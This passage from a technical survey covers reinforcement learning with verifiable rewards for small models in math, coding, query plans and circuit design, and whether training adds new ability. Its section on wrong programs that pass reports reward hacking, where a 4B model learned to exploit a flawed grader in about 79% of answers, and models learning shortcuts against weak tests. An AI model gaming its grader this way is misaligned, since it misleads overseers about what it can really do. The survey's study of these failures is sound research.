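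JustRL's gain probably holds up too, judging by measurements from its developers, He and colleagues. They report a gain of 16 points on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. They measured the starting checkpoint at 22.4% and DeepScaleR at 28.7%, close to the 22.3% and 30.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues found, so there is little reason to suspect an understated baseline. JustRL also lacks a random-reward run, but its gain is more than three times the largest gain from an uninformative reward on AIME 2025.

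Among runs from base models, Open Reasoner Zero comes closest to a gain that survives re-measurement. It scored 15.7% on AIME 2025, up from zero, but the fairer comparison is with the instruction-tuned version of the same base model, which scored 7.3%, leaving a gain of about 8 points. Oat-Zero's improvement on MinervaMath may also be real, though its final score of 34.4% is no better than the 35.0% of Qwen's instruction-tuned model.

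The Open-RS gains could be due to chance, and STILL-3's gain on new problems is too small to count. Where researchers have measured a gain only on MATH-500 with a Qwen2.5 base model, they cannot tell how much of it is real without a more reliable baseline score, newer problems and a training run with random rewards.

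## Gains in coding and other tasks a program can score

In mathematics, the verifier compares the model's answer with a stored one, while in coding it runs the model's program and checks the results on a limited set of inputs. Running programs takes more compute and leaves more room for error, but the same method works for other outputs that software can run and measure, such as database query plans and circuit designs.

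### How tests become a reward

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal coding verifier. The verifier saves the model's program and the tests in a temporary folder, then runs the tests with a three-second limit. The reward is 1 if every test passes, and 0 if any test fails or the time runs out. A real training run also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access and limited computing resources, because nobody has checked the code before it runs.

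*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this all-or-nothing reward. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) instead rewards the share of hidden tests that a program passes. This lets GRPO compare the programs in a group even when none fully works, but it also rewards programs that solve nothing. If half the tests for a yes-or-no problem expect "no", a program that always prints "no" earns 0.5. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the developers of DeepCoder, a family of coding models, chose the all-or-nothing reward partly to discourage programs that print memorized answers.

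Checking programs by running tests takes much longer than checking mathematics answers. With 64 parallel workers, Chen and colleagues needed 3.9 seconds to check 1,024 mathematics answers and 552.4 seconds to check 1,024 programs, or about 35 seconds of a worker's time per program. One of their training steps with eight answers per problem produces 1,024 answers, so if their 128 H100 GPUs sat idle while the programs were checked, each step would waste about 20 GPU-hours. They therefore trained on mathematics and code separately, so that checking programs would not delay the mathematics training.

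Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, found that running tests roughly doubled training time for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, compared with rewards that only check the code's format or syntax. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes reducing this delay by giving each rollout its own container, which can run the few hardest tests first. If one fails, the rest can be skipped because the reward is all-or-nothing.

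### Wrong programs that pass

Suppose a problem asks for the largest number in a list, and its only tests are [1, 2, 3], [4, 9] and [5]. This program passes all three:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    return numbers[-1]
```

The program returns the last number, which happens to be the largest in every test, so it passes every test but would fail on [9, 4]. A special-cased program would go further and check for the three exact lists used in the tests.

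*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes wrong programs that pass because the tests are incomplete from reward hacking, in which the model actively exploits a weakness in the grading. Small models can learn reward hacking too. In *Steering RL Training*, a 4-billion-parameter model trained against a flawed grader went from almost never exploiting the flaw to doing so in about 79% of its answers.

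Incomplete tests may do less damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP collection, using two different sets of tests to compute the reward. One was the original set, with about three tests per task, and the other was a separate set with about 105 per task. Each run lasted 400 steps, with five random seeds per test set. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, and about 48% of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs rather than failing because of quirks in the larger set. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with more tests scored only 0.2 points higher.

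The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The weak tests therefore seem to have rewarded existing errors without leading the model to exploit them. Two other models with 1 to 1.3 billion parameters gave similar results. Zhang also found a way to predict the problem with little compute. Before training, he sampled 16 programs per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with where the wrong rewards later occurred.

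Chen and colleagues found more serious harm when they added contest problems with weak tests to their training data. Accuracy on new problems dropped suddenly partway through the run. They suspect that the model learned to ignore unusual cases or to write brute-force solutions that are too slow for stricter tests. Contest problems leave more room for such shortcuts than short MBPP tasks do, which may explain the greater harm. However, Zhang's comparison better isolates the effect of weak tests, because Zhang changed only the tests, while Chen and colleagues also changed the mix of problems.

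Adding tests can also cause correct programs to be rejected. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 20.3% to 3.0%, but also cut the share of correct programs that passed from 100% to 80.5%. Chen and colleagues found that training on problems with faulty tests that reject correct programs made progress level off early.

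### Contest problems

DeepCoder and AceReason-Nemotron are the best-known runs from 2025. Both started from DeepSeek's distilled models, and their progress was measured on LiveCodeBench problems published between August 2024 and early February 2025. The table also includes the two models from Ouyang and colleagues, who used the benchmark's sixth release. Scores are comparable only within a row or between rows with the same release.

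| Starting checkpoint | Training | LiveCodeBench release | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | DeepCoder, code | fifth | 16.9% | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B | AceReason-Nemotron, mathematics | fifth | 37.6% | 44.4% |
| The resulting 7B model | AceReason-Nemotron, code | fifth | 44.4% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Ouyang and colleagues, code | sixth | 29.7% | 29.1% |
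| Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct | Ouyang and colleagues, code | sixth | 33.4% | 33.6% |

Agentica's *DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview*, the model card for the smallest DeepCoder, lists about 24,000 training problems. Some came from LiveCodeBench, but only from contests up to July 2024, so they don't overlap with the test period. Training used GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit and no KL penalty, and left cut-off answers out of the update. The model's rating on the contest site Codeforces also rose from 615 to 963, or from the 2nd percentile of contestants to about the 28th.

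Finding good problems was a large part of the work on DeepCoder. Luo and colleagues found that some public coding collections were too easy and others had flawed or missing tests, so they kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. Each problem also needed at least five tests, according to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*. Even so, Chen and colleagues found wrong solutions that passed all of DeepCoder's tests for a problem.

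The only published training compute figure is for the 14-billion-parameter DeepCoder, which took two and a half weeks on 32 H100s, or about 13,400 GPU-hours. Its gain depends on the limit on output length. Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview* reports a score of 60.6% with a limit of 64,000 tokens, compared with 53.0% for the starting checkpoint. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the trained model scores lower than the starting checkpoint, at 45.6% compared with 50.2%, because the limit often cuts off its longer answers.

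For the coding stage of AceReason-Nemotron, Chen and colleagues kept only 8,520 problems. They discarded any that DeepSeek-R1 failed in all eight attempts, since many of these may be faulty, and trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the easier problems first. The math and coding stages together added 14 points on the fifth release of LiveCodeBench and 10 on newer problems from the sixth. At this size, reinforcement learning matched distillation for code but didn't beat it. AceReason-Nemotron scores 51.8% on the fifth-release problems, compared with 51.3% for OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA trained by distillation. On the newer problems, AceReason-Nemotron scores 44.1% and the distilled model 46.1%.

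The runs by Ouyang and colleagues were much smaller, with up to 719 steps on a single H200 GPU, and LiveCodeBench scores barely moved. On the easier HumanEval test, the Qwen model rose from 88.4% to 91.5%, or five more problems out of 164. A reward that checked the code for errors without running it did about as well on LiveCodeBench, at 30.0% and 33.7%, so running the code against tests added little in these runs. The gains were probably small because the training was short, neither model had learned to reason at length, and the runs used only hard problems, which leave many groups without a correct program.

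Larger gains are possible on easy problems. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) reports a rise from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. The reward combined test results with a score for how closely the program's data flow matched a reference solution. As with the mathematics gains, a badly measured starting score could account for part of the rise. MBPP is also too easy to be a good measure of contest programming ability.

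### Does mathematics training improve code?

AceReason-Nemotron's first stage used about 49,000 mathematics problems and no code, yet it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score by 6.8 points. Scores rose in every problem category, most in mathematical ones such as counting and combinatorics. Later training on code helped more with strings, graphs and simulation, which depend more on programming skill. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* repeated the result with stronger SFT checkpoints, and mathematics training narrowed the coding gap between two of them from 5.5 points to 1.6.

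Reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't always improve coding. Chen and colleagues also evaluated AReal-boba-RL-7B, another model trained this way. It scored 61.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.5% for DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, but only 34.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 37.6% for DeepSeek's model.

The evidence that training on code improves mathematics is weaker than the evidence for the reverse. AceReason-Nemotron's coding stage, which followed its mathematics training, had little effect, raising its AIME 2024 score by 1.0 point and lowering its AIME 2025 score by 0.8. The 14-billion-parameter DeepCoder, trained only on code, improved more. Chen and colleagues measured it at 71.0% on AIME 2024 and 56.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 69.7% and 50.2% for its starting checkpoint. Code training may help more when a model hasn't already been through reinforcement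 learning on mathematics, but two runs at different sizes aren't enough to establish that.

### VibeThinker-3B

By June 2026, small models were scoring far higher than these. Xu and colleagues report that VibeThinker-3B scored 80.2% on the sixth release of LiveCodeBench, averaged over eight attempts, compared with 62.0% for Qwen3.5-4B and 80.8% for the far larger DeepSeek V3.2.

Since that release contains no problems from after April 2025, Xu and colleagues also tested the model on LeetCode contests held between April 25 and May 31, 2026. Of its 128 submissions, 123 (96.1%) passed all hidden tests, so its LiveCodeBench score probably doesn't come mainly from memorized problems. But the submissions cover only 32 problems, with four attempts at each. Several much larger models scored between 95% and 100%, so the contests were too easy to separate the best models. On OJBench, a harder set of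 contest problems, VibeThinker-3B scored 38.6% and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 48.4%, a gap that doesn't appear on LiveCodeBench.

SFT probably contributed most of VibeThinker's coding ability. The developers ran the teacher models' programs and removed those that failed before using the rest for SFT. They report no coding score from after SFT but before reinforcement learning, so the exact contribution of each stage is unknown. But Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family as VibeThinker's base, scored only 29.7% in the evaluation by Ouyang and colleagues. Reinforcement learning would have had to add several times as many points as it did in AceReason-Nemotron to explain most of the 50-point difference between the two models.

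### Work in real repositories

A contest problem calls for one short program, but in a real code repository the model has to work as an agent, finding the relevant files, editing them and running commands over many steps. *The Verification Horizon* describes how developers create a reward for this work. They take a past change that fixed a reported issue, separate the fix from its tests, and restore the repository to its state before the fix. The agent then attempts its own fix, and the reward depends on whether the tests pass.

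The usual measure is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which solved 27.6% of the issues after SFT and 33.4% after reinforcement learning. This modest gain of 29 issues is unlikely to be due to chance. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reached 38.9% with a model of the same size, or 40.7% with extra search at test time. The two projects used different software to connect the model to the repository, so the difference in their scores may not come from training alone.

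Size seems to matter more in repository work than in contests. The 30-billion-parameter version of SWE-TRACE solved 63.5% of the issues, almost 25 percentage points more than the small version. By contrast, VibeThinker-3B nearly matches DeepSeek V3.2 on LiveCodeBench. These are different models with different training, so the comparison is rough. But repository work also requires knowing many libraries and keeping track of long sessions, and both are harder for a small model.

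Weak tests are common in repository tasks too. Zhang cites an audit by Rajan of SWE-bench Verified and a similar collection, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong fix. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) strengthened the tests for 4,909 repository tasks and, on nearly all of them, compared training with the original and stronger tests. By step 250, the run with the original tests had set aside 40.9% of tasks as mastered, compared with 29.0% for the run with stronger tests. Some of the apparent mastery in the first run must have come from wrong fixes that the original tests accepted.

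### Choosing database query plans

Some tasks have no single correct output, but software can measure how good an output is. One such task is choosing a database query plan, which sets the order in which tables are joined and the methods used to join them. Every valid plan returns the same rows, but some take far longer than others. The database system Postgres picks a plan using estimates, which can be badly wrong.

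Bansal (2026), in *Training a 4B model to produce 81% faster query plans than Postgres*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to suggest better plans. The model writes hints about the joins, Postgres runs the query with them, and the reward depends on the time compared with Postgres's default plan. In an example where the default takes 118 milliseconds, a plan that takes 74 earns +0.47 and one that takes 163 earns −0.32. These values match

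$$
r=\log\frac{t_{\text{default}}}{t_{\text{plan}}},
$$

which treats speedups and slowdowns equally. Halving the time earns +0.69, and doubling it earns −0.69.

The untrained model failed to produce a plan for 99 of the 113 test queries, so reinforcement learning alone would have had few plans to learn from. Bansal first used SFT on about 500 sessions of GPT-6 Astra, a much larger OpenAI model, working on the task, and then used a variant of GRPO. The trained model cut the total time for the 113 queries by 44.7% compared with Postgres's default plans. The 81% in the title is the same result expressed as an increase in speed, since a job that takes 55.3% of the time runs 1.81 times as fast.

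Query time is a noisy reward. A query runs faster if its data is already in memory, and other programs on the machine can slow it down. Bansal therefore had to build a measurement set-up that reduced this noise, as well as rent two H100 GPUs for training.

### Sizing analog circuits

In *SLIC*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to adjust the component sizes of amplifier circuits. Each task gives the model a circuit and targets for gain, power consumption, bandwidth and phase margin (a measure of stability). The model proposes changes, a simulator reports the effect, and the model tries again, for up to eight turns. Training began with SFT on sessions by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers set each session's target to the best performance it had reached, so even a session without a fixed goal became an example of meeting one.

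During reinforcement learning, the model proposes several changes to the same circuit, and the simulator scores each one. GRPO compares the scores, and one of the resulting circuits becomes the starting point for the next turn. Each change therefore gets its own feedback, whereas a single reward at the end would also credit bad changes that later ones repaired.

A circuit that doesn't amplify at all can use very little power. To keep the model from earning reward this way, Xu, Gao and colleagues give no credit for power, bandwidth or phase margin unless the gain is positive. Removing this rule and a similar one against distorted signals lowered the success rate by 4.3 points on familiar circuit types and 7.0 on new ones. A design that misses a target scores below 1, and one that meets all four scores between 1 and 1.5, depending on how far it exceeds them. The model can therefore still learn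 from a group in which every design succeeds. In a separate comparison, the bonus for exceeding the targets added 8.5 points on familiar circuits and 12.1 on new ones.

The table shows how often each method met all four targets within eight turns. Bayesian optimization, a standard numerical search method, was instead given a matched number of simulations. The last column covers six circuit types that the researchers kept out of training.

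| Method | 35 training circuit types | 6 new circuit types |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| After SFT | 26.5% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the SFT teacher | 38.6% | 26.7% |
| Bayesian optimization | 61.6% | 31.8% |
| SLIC, next step chosen at random | 87.1% | 70.6% |
| SLIC, better steps favored | 84.3% | 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.6% | 86.2% |

Reinforcement learning took about 39 hours on two B200 GPUs, or 78 GPU-hours, and raised the model's score far above its teacher's. Most of the skill carried over to new circuits, although six types are a small sample. The remaining gap to GPT-6 Astra comes from the two simplest types. On the other four, the two models each solved 82.5% of the tasks.

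Performance fell further on a commercial manufacturer's transistor models, which are more realistic than the public ones used in training. Success on new circuit types dropped from 70.6% to 49.9%, still about 29 points above the SFT checkpoint. Some targets may be harder to reach with the commercial transistors, because the researchers chose those targets using the public models.

The starting checkpoint mattered more than its size. With the same recipe, the older Qwen3-8B reached only 39.8% on familiar circuits and 29.0% on new ones, although it has twice as many parameters as the newer model. Both models had scored below 3% on the familiar circuits before training. SFT raised Qwen3-8B to 13.0%, half the newer model's score, so the gap was there before reinforcement learning.

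Query plans and circuits suit this kind of training because they can be scored by measurement, which requires no stored answer and gives graded rewards. GRPO can therefore learn even when every attempt works or every attempt falls short. For circuits, a small model that runs locally is also useful because manufacturers' transistor models often can't be shared outside the company.

The measurement must also reflect what the user wants. Query plans are unusually safe because hints affect only a query's speed, so even a bad plan returns the right rows. Writing the query itself is riskier because, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, a query can return the expected output even when its logic is wrong. For example, a query for customers in Paris, France, that doesn't specify the country returns the correct rows until the database gains a customer in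 Paris, Texas.

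## Whether training adds ability or selects what is already there

A real gain in accuracy may mean that the model has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or that it has become more reliable on problem​s it already solved occasionally. The difference matters most for small models. If reinforcement learning only selects among solutions the model can already produce, pre-training and distillation set a limit that a longer run can't raise.

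### The sceptical argument

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that training selects abilities the model already has.

1. Pass@k at large k shows which problems a model can solve, because one success in several hundred attempts is enough to count.
2. Trained models win at k = 1, but their base models overtake them at large k.
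3. The trained model's solutions are ones that the base model could already have written.
4. Current RLVR therefore adds no new reasoning ability, and it often narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

One study compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training, on six mathematics tests and three coding tests. On MinervaMath, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points when each had 128 attempts per problem. Two other trained models started almost 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

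An example with two problems shows how pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the solve rate on A to 90% and cuts the rate on B to 0.1%. With a solve rate of $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, which gives these averages over the two problems:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
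|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 51% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 61% |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but the base model might do better if the user can sample 256 programs and run tests on all of them.

### What 256 attempts can show

A model can reach a correct final answer through wrong reasoning. On AIME, random guessing among the 1,000 possible answers would have a 23% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024, although models don't guess at random.

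Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether base models reached correct answers through sound reasoning, using problems with a solve rate below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024, leaving out one unclear case. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain most of the base models' successes, although the AIME sample is small. A program that passes every test is much harder to guess than a math answer, and the coding results followed the same pattern.

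A problem can also be judged beyond a model's ability when the model sometimes solves it. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 28% chance of failing 256 attempts in a row. Failing all 256 therefore shows only that success is rare, and the same unchanged model may solve the problem in one set of 256 attempts and not in another.

### Base models don't always overtake

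The claim that base models outperform their RL-trained versions on pass@k at large k holds less widely than early results suggested. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with ordinary RLVR and tested each on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Pass@256 rose in seven of the 15 comparisons, fell in six and stayed the same in two. The average change was −0.5 points, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 10 to 18 points on every test.

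Smaller models show losses too. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and compared which problems it could solve before and after. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems but could solve 5.4% that it couldn't before, so the total barely changed. On the MBPP programming tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model's pass@1 score rose from 42.3% to 56.7%, while its pass@256 score fell from 91.5% to 85.6%.

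The third premise is that the base model could already have written the trained model's solutions. Part of the evidence is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Yue and colleagues found that a base model gave its trained version's answers low perplexity, similar to that of its own most typical answers, but they compared answers to only two AIME problems. They also found that a base model solved nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that its trained version solved.

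### Problems that become solvable during training

A model's average score can fall even as it learns to solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set and tracked its results on 976 problems from three other tests. The base model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of these problems. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 at least once. After 20 passes, it solved 38 of them, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

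Many of these changes could be due to chance. If the solve rate on a problem hasn't changed, each success is equally likely to fall in the earlier or the later set of attempts. The probability that all $c$ successes fall in the later set is then about $1/2^c$, which is below 5% only when there are at least five successes. Three of the 70 early gains and three of the 38 final gains met that threshold. With 265 problems tested, even some of those could be due to chance. By the same standard, 32 of the 152 losses are unlikely to be due to chance, so this run gives much better evidence of lost ability than of new ability.

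Chen and colleagues explain the losses by what they call overtraining. The benefit to pass@k of a small increase in a problem's solve rate is

$$
\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}.
$$

If one of eight rollouts is correct, the estimated solve rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem therefore can't raise its pass@256. It can still make the model concentrate on the kinds of solution it already produces most often, which makes rarer solutions to other problems less likely. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average pass@1 on two of the tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of that loss and saved three quarters of the compute.

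The proposed remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives groups with no correct answer about three times the weight of groups with one correct answer, and gives no weight to groups in which at least half the answers are correct. GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose answers are all wrong, but BBG gives each of those answers a reward of −1, which shifts probability from them to other possible answers.

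| Test | Base model, pass@256 | BBG, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 63.3% |

The only large gain is three AIME problems, from a single training run. The method seems mainly to prevent losses, and its accuracy on a single attempt is lower than GRPO's (37.1% against 39.6% on OlympiadBench).

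Kim and colleagues reduce the losses by computing every fifth or tenth update differently. Their method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that makes the training objective worse, computes the update there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights where small changes do little harm and, according to their analysis, slows the growth of the gap between common and rare correct solutions. The extra gradient computation added less than 1% to the time of the steps that used it.

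With this change, the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost fell from 6.3% to 2.8%, and the share it gained rose from 5.4% to 6.3%. Average pass@256 rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, but the confidence intervals overlap. The new method also scored 1.2 to 3.4 points higher each time the comparison was repeated with two other algorithms and a second model. The coding result is clearer, at 89.6% against 85.6% for GRPO, but it is still below the untrained model's 91.5%.

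These results show that changes to the training recipe can prevent much of the fall in pass@k, which weakens the argument that the fall reflects a limit of reinforcement learning. They give less support to the claim that training lets models solve problems they could not solve before.

### Longer training and more rollouts

Yue and colleagues raised the possibility that the runs they studied may have been too short or explored too little. When they increased rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

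Researchers at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps in their ProRL project and argued that prolonged training widens the range of problems a model can solve. The model eventually stopped improving. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training from the 3,000-step checkpoint with 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16, and performance in mathematics started rising again. Continued training with 16 rollouts brought no further gain and later made the model worse.

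Their explanation concerns the answers that the model doesn't happen to sample. They analyse one update to the probabilities of single tokens, some correct and some incorrect. If $Q_+$ and $Q_-$ are the total probabilities of the correct and incorrect tokens, the update changes $Q_+$ by

$$
\Delta Q_+=\frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(R_c-S)\,Q_-A_2+(S-R_w)\,Q_+B_2+S\,(Q_+U_--Q_-U_+)\Big].
$$

- $N$ is the number of samples and $\eta$ the step size.
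- $R_c$ and $R_w$ are the rewards for correct and incorrect tokens, and $S$ is the sum of the sampled tokens' rewards, each multiplied by the token's probability.
- $A_2$ and $B_2$ are the sums of the squared probabilities of the sampled correct and incorrect tokens.
- $U_+$ and $U_-$ are the same sums for correct and incorrect tokens that the model didn't sample.

The first two terms come from raising the probability of correct tokens in the sample and lowering that of incorrect ones, and they are never negative. The last term can be negative, because raising the probability of sampled tokens can lower that of correct tokens outside the sample. A token of probability $p$ adds on average $p^2(1-p)^N$ to the unsampled sums. For a correct token with a probability of 1%, the chance of missing it falls from 85% with 16 samples to 0.6% with 512, so the last term nearly vanishes.

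This argument applies less directly to real answers, because a long solution involves thousands of tokens and 512 rollouts cover a tiny share of the possible solutions. Liu and colleagues also doubled the context limit to 16,384 tokens when they resumed training, which may account for some of the gain over the old checkpoint. A better average score doesn't settle whether training adds ability, since a model that solves the same problems more reliably also scores higher.

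The larger groups also nearly doubled the speed of text generation, because the GPUs spent less time waiting for memory. Fewer groups were wasted because they were uniform. The run still needed 64 H100s, which cost far more than most people spend on training a model of this size.

### Adding a few worked solutions

Cai and colleagues report much larger gains in coverage than ordinary RLVR brings. Their curriculum has three steps, which they repeat three times.

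1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, which sorts the problems by how many attempts the first success takes.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model can solve, half of them just inside it and half just outside, and the model goes through SFT on these solutions.
3. GRPO trains the model on a range of problems chosen to include hard ones while leaving enough with mixed results.

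After training, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than at the starting checkpoints. Those checkpoints had failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts each, counting each model's failures separately. The trained models solved 226 of them.

The result doesn't refute the sceptical argument, because the teacher supplied solutions from outside. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, unlike RLVR, widens coverage. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored clearly higher than its base model at every k they tested. The curriculum result suggests that a few dozen worked solutions may be enough, if they are close to the model's limit.

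An 8-billion-parameter distilled reasoning model scored 0% on AIME 2024 at pass@1 before training, while DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scores about 29% in other evaluations. The prompt or the length limit probably lowered the larger model's score, and some of the measured gains may come from learning to finish an answer. Some of the problem counts also don't match the scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems, but the count is 86.

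### Small gains per step

Reinforcement learning might also create new abilities by improving existing ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a problem that takes five steps. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, this rises to $0.7^5$, or about 17%. The model now solves the problem in about one in six attempts, without having learned any new kind of step.

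They tested this with four invented systems of calculation, so that models couldn't rely on memorized answers. In one, each element is a row of three letters, and combining two elements means adding the alphabet positions of corresponding letters, starting again at A after Z. With A as 0, combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained models of about 3 to 12 billion parameters for 100 GRPO steps on single combinations, then tested them on problems that needed two to five.

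Of the longer problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% had a solve rate of at least 12.5% afterwards. The solve rate on this 22.6% averaged about 60%, which is far too high to be chance. Success on the longer problems also correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

Whether the rise in solve rate from 0.24% to 17% counts as new ability depends on the definition. At 0.24%, a model has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024, so a sceptic would say that it already had the ability. For someone using the model, however, the rise turns a useless tool into one that works with a few retries.

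The experiment suits the theory unusually well because every long problem is a chain of steps the model has practised. Competition problems, by contrast, often need an idea that the model doesn't have. If the model has no chance of getting one step of a five-step problem right, improving the other four leaves its chance of solving the whole problem at zero. In the experiment, training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps they had already mastered.

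### Which tokens change

Another way to look for new ability is to compare the base model and the trained model token by token. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had base models answer the MATH-500 problems, always picking the most likely token. At each position, they checked whether the model trained with reinforcement learning gave a different token the highest probability after the same text.

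| Base model and training | New choice within the base model's top five | New choice outside the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% |

Reinforcement learning changed the top-ranked token at only 1 to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was already uncertain. On average, the new token had ranked about second in the base model. Akgül and colleagues state that they saw no new token from outside the base model's top five, but their own figures contradict this. The PPO model produced about one such token in an 800-token answer, and the other models produced far fewer. Even so few could matter if, as they argue, a few tokens can redirect a whole solution.

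They then let the base model write answers and swapped in the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. This necessarily reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, because when both models always pick their most likely token, correcting every disagreement produces the trained model's answer. In a more informative test, they used the trained model's choice only where the base model's entropy was above a threshold. This affected 1.2 to 8.3% of the tokens. It matched the trained model's accuracy for one pair of models, came close for another and recovered part of the gain for the other two. Inserting random alternatives brought no improvement.

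The gain also requires changing few parameters. An adapter with 0.5% as many parameters as Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on 100 problems to imitate the GRPO model, matched that model's accuracy. This fits the earlier result that training 13 parameters achieved much of the full gain. Random rewards can't teach any mathematics, so the improvements they produce also suggest that training selects abilities the model already has.

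All of this supports the view that training selects among tokens, but that selection can produce a solution the base model would almost never write. Suppose a solution depends on 20 choices, and the base model gives the right token a probability of 20% at each one. It would make all 20 choices correctly about once in 100 trillion attempts, so sampling from it would not realistically produce the solution, even though every token was among its top candidates.

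### Similar scores for $4

If training only needs to change a few choices, a full reinforcement learning run may be unnecessary. Akgül and colleagues built a cheaper method, ReasonMaxxer, on that idea. The base model writes 20 answers to each of 150 problems, and the software keeps 50 problems that have both correct and incorrect answers. It then trains a LoRA adapter on those 1,000 answers, with the loss

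$$
\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t\in D}A\,\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})+0.2\sum_{t\notin D}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big),
$$

where each sum stands for an average over its tokens. $D$ is the set of positions where the base model's entropy is above a threshold, and $A$ is the same advantage that GRPO uses. At those positions, training makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of incorrect answers less likely. Everywhere else, it keeps the model close to the base model.

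The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests, alongside those of the best-scoring model that another team had trained with reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint.

| Starting checkpoint | Before | Reinforcement learning | ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | 28.7% ($200) | 28.2% ($4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 48.5% ($6,300) | 47.2% ($5) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.9% | 46.1% ($600) | 46.3% ($5) |
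| Qwen3-4B | 28.2% | 40.6% ($4,600) | 47.6% ($4) |
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | 31.9% | 35.6% ($2,268) | 40.1% ($4) |

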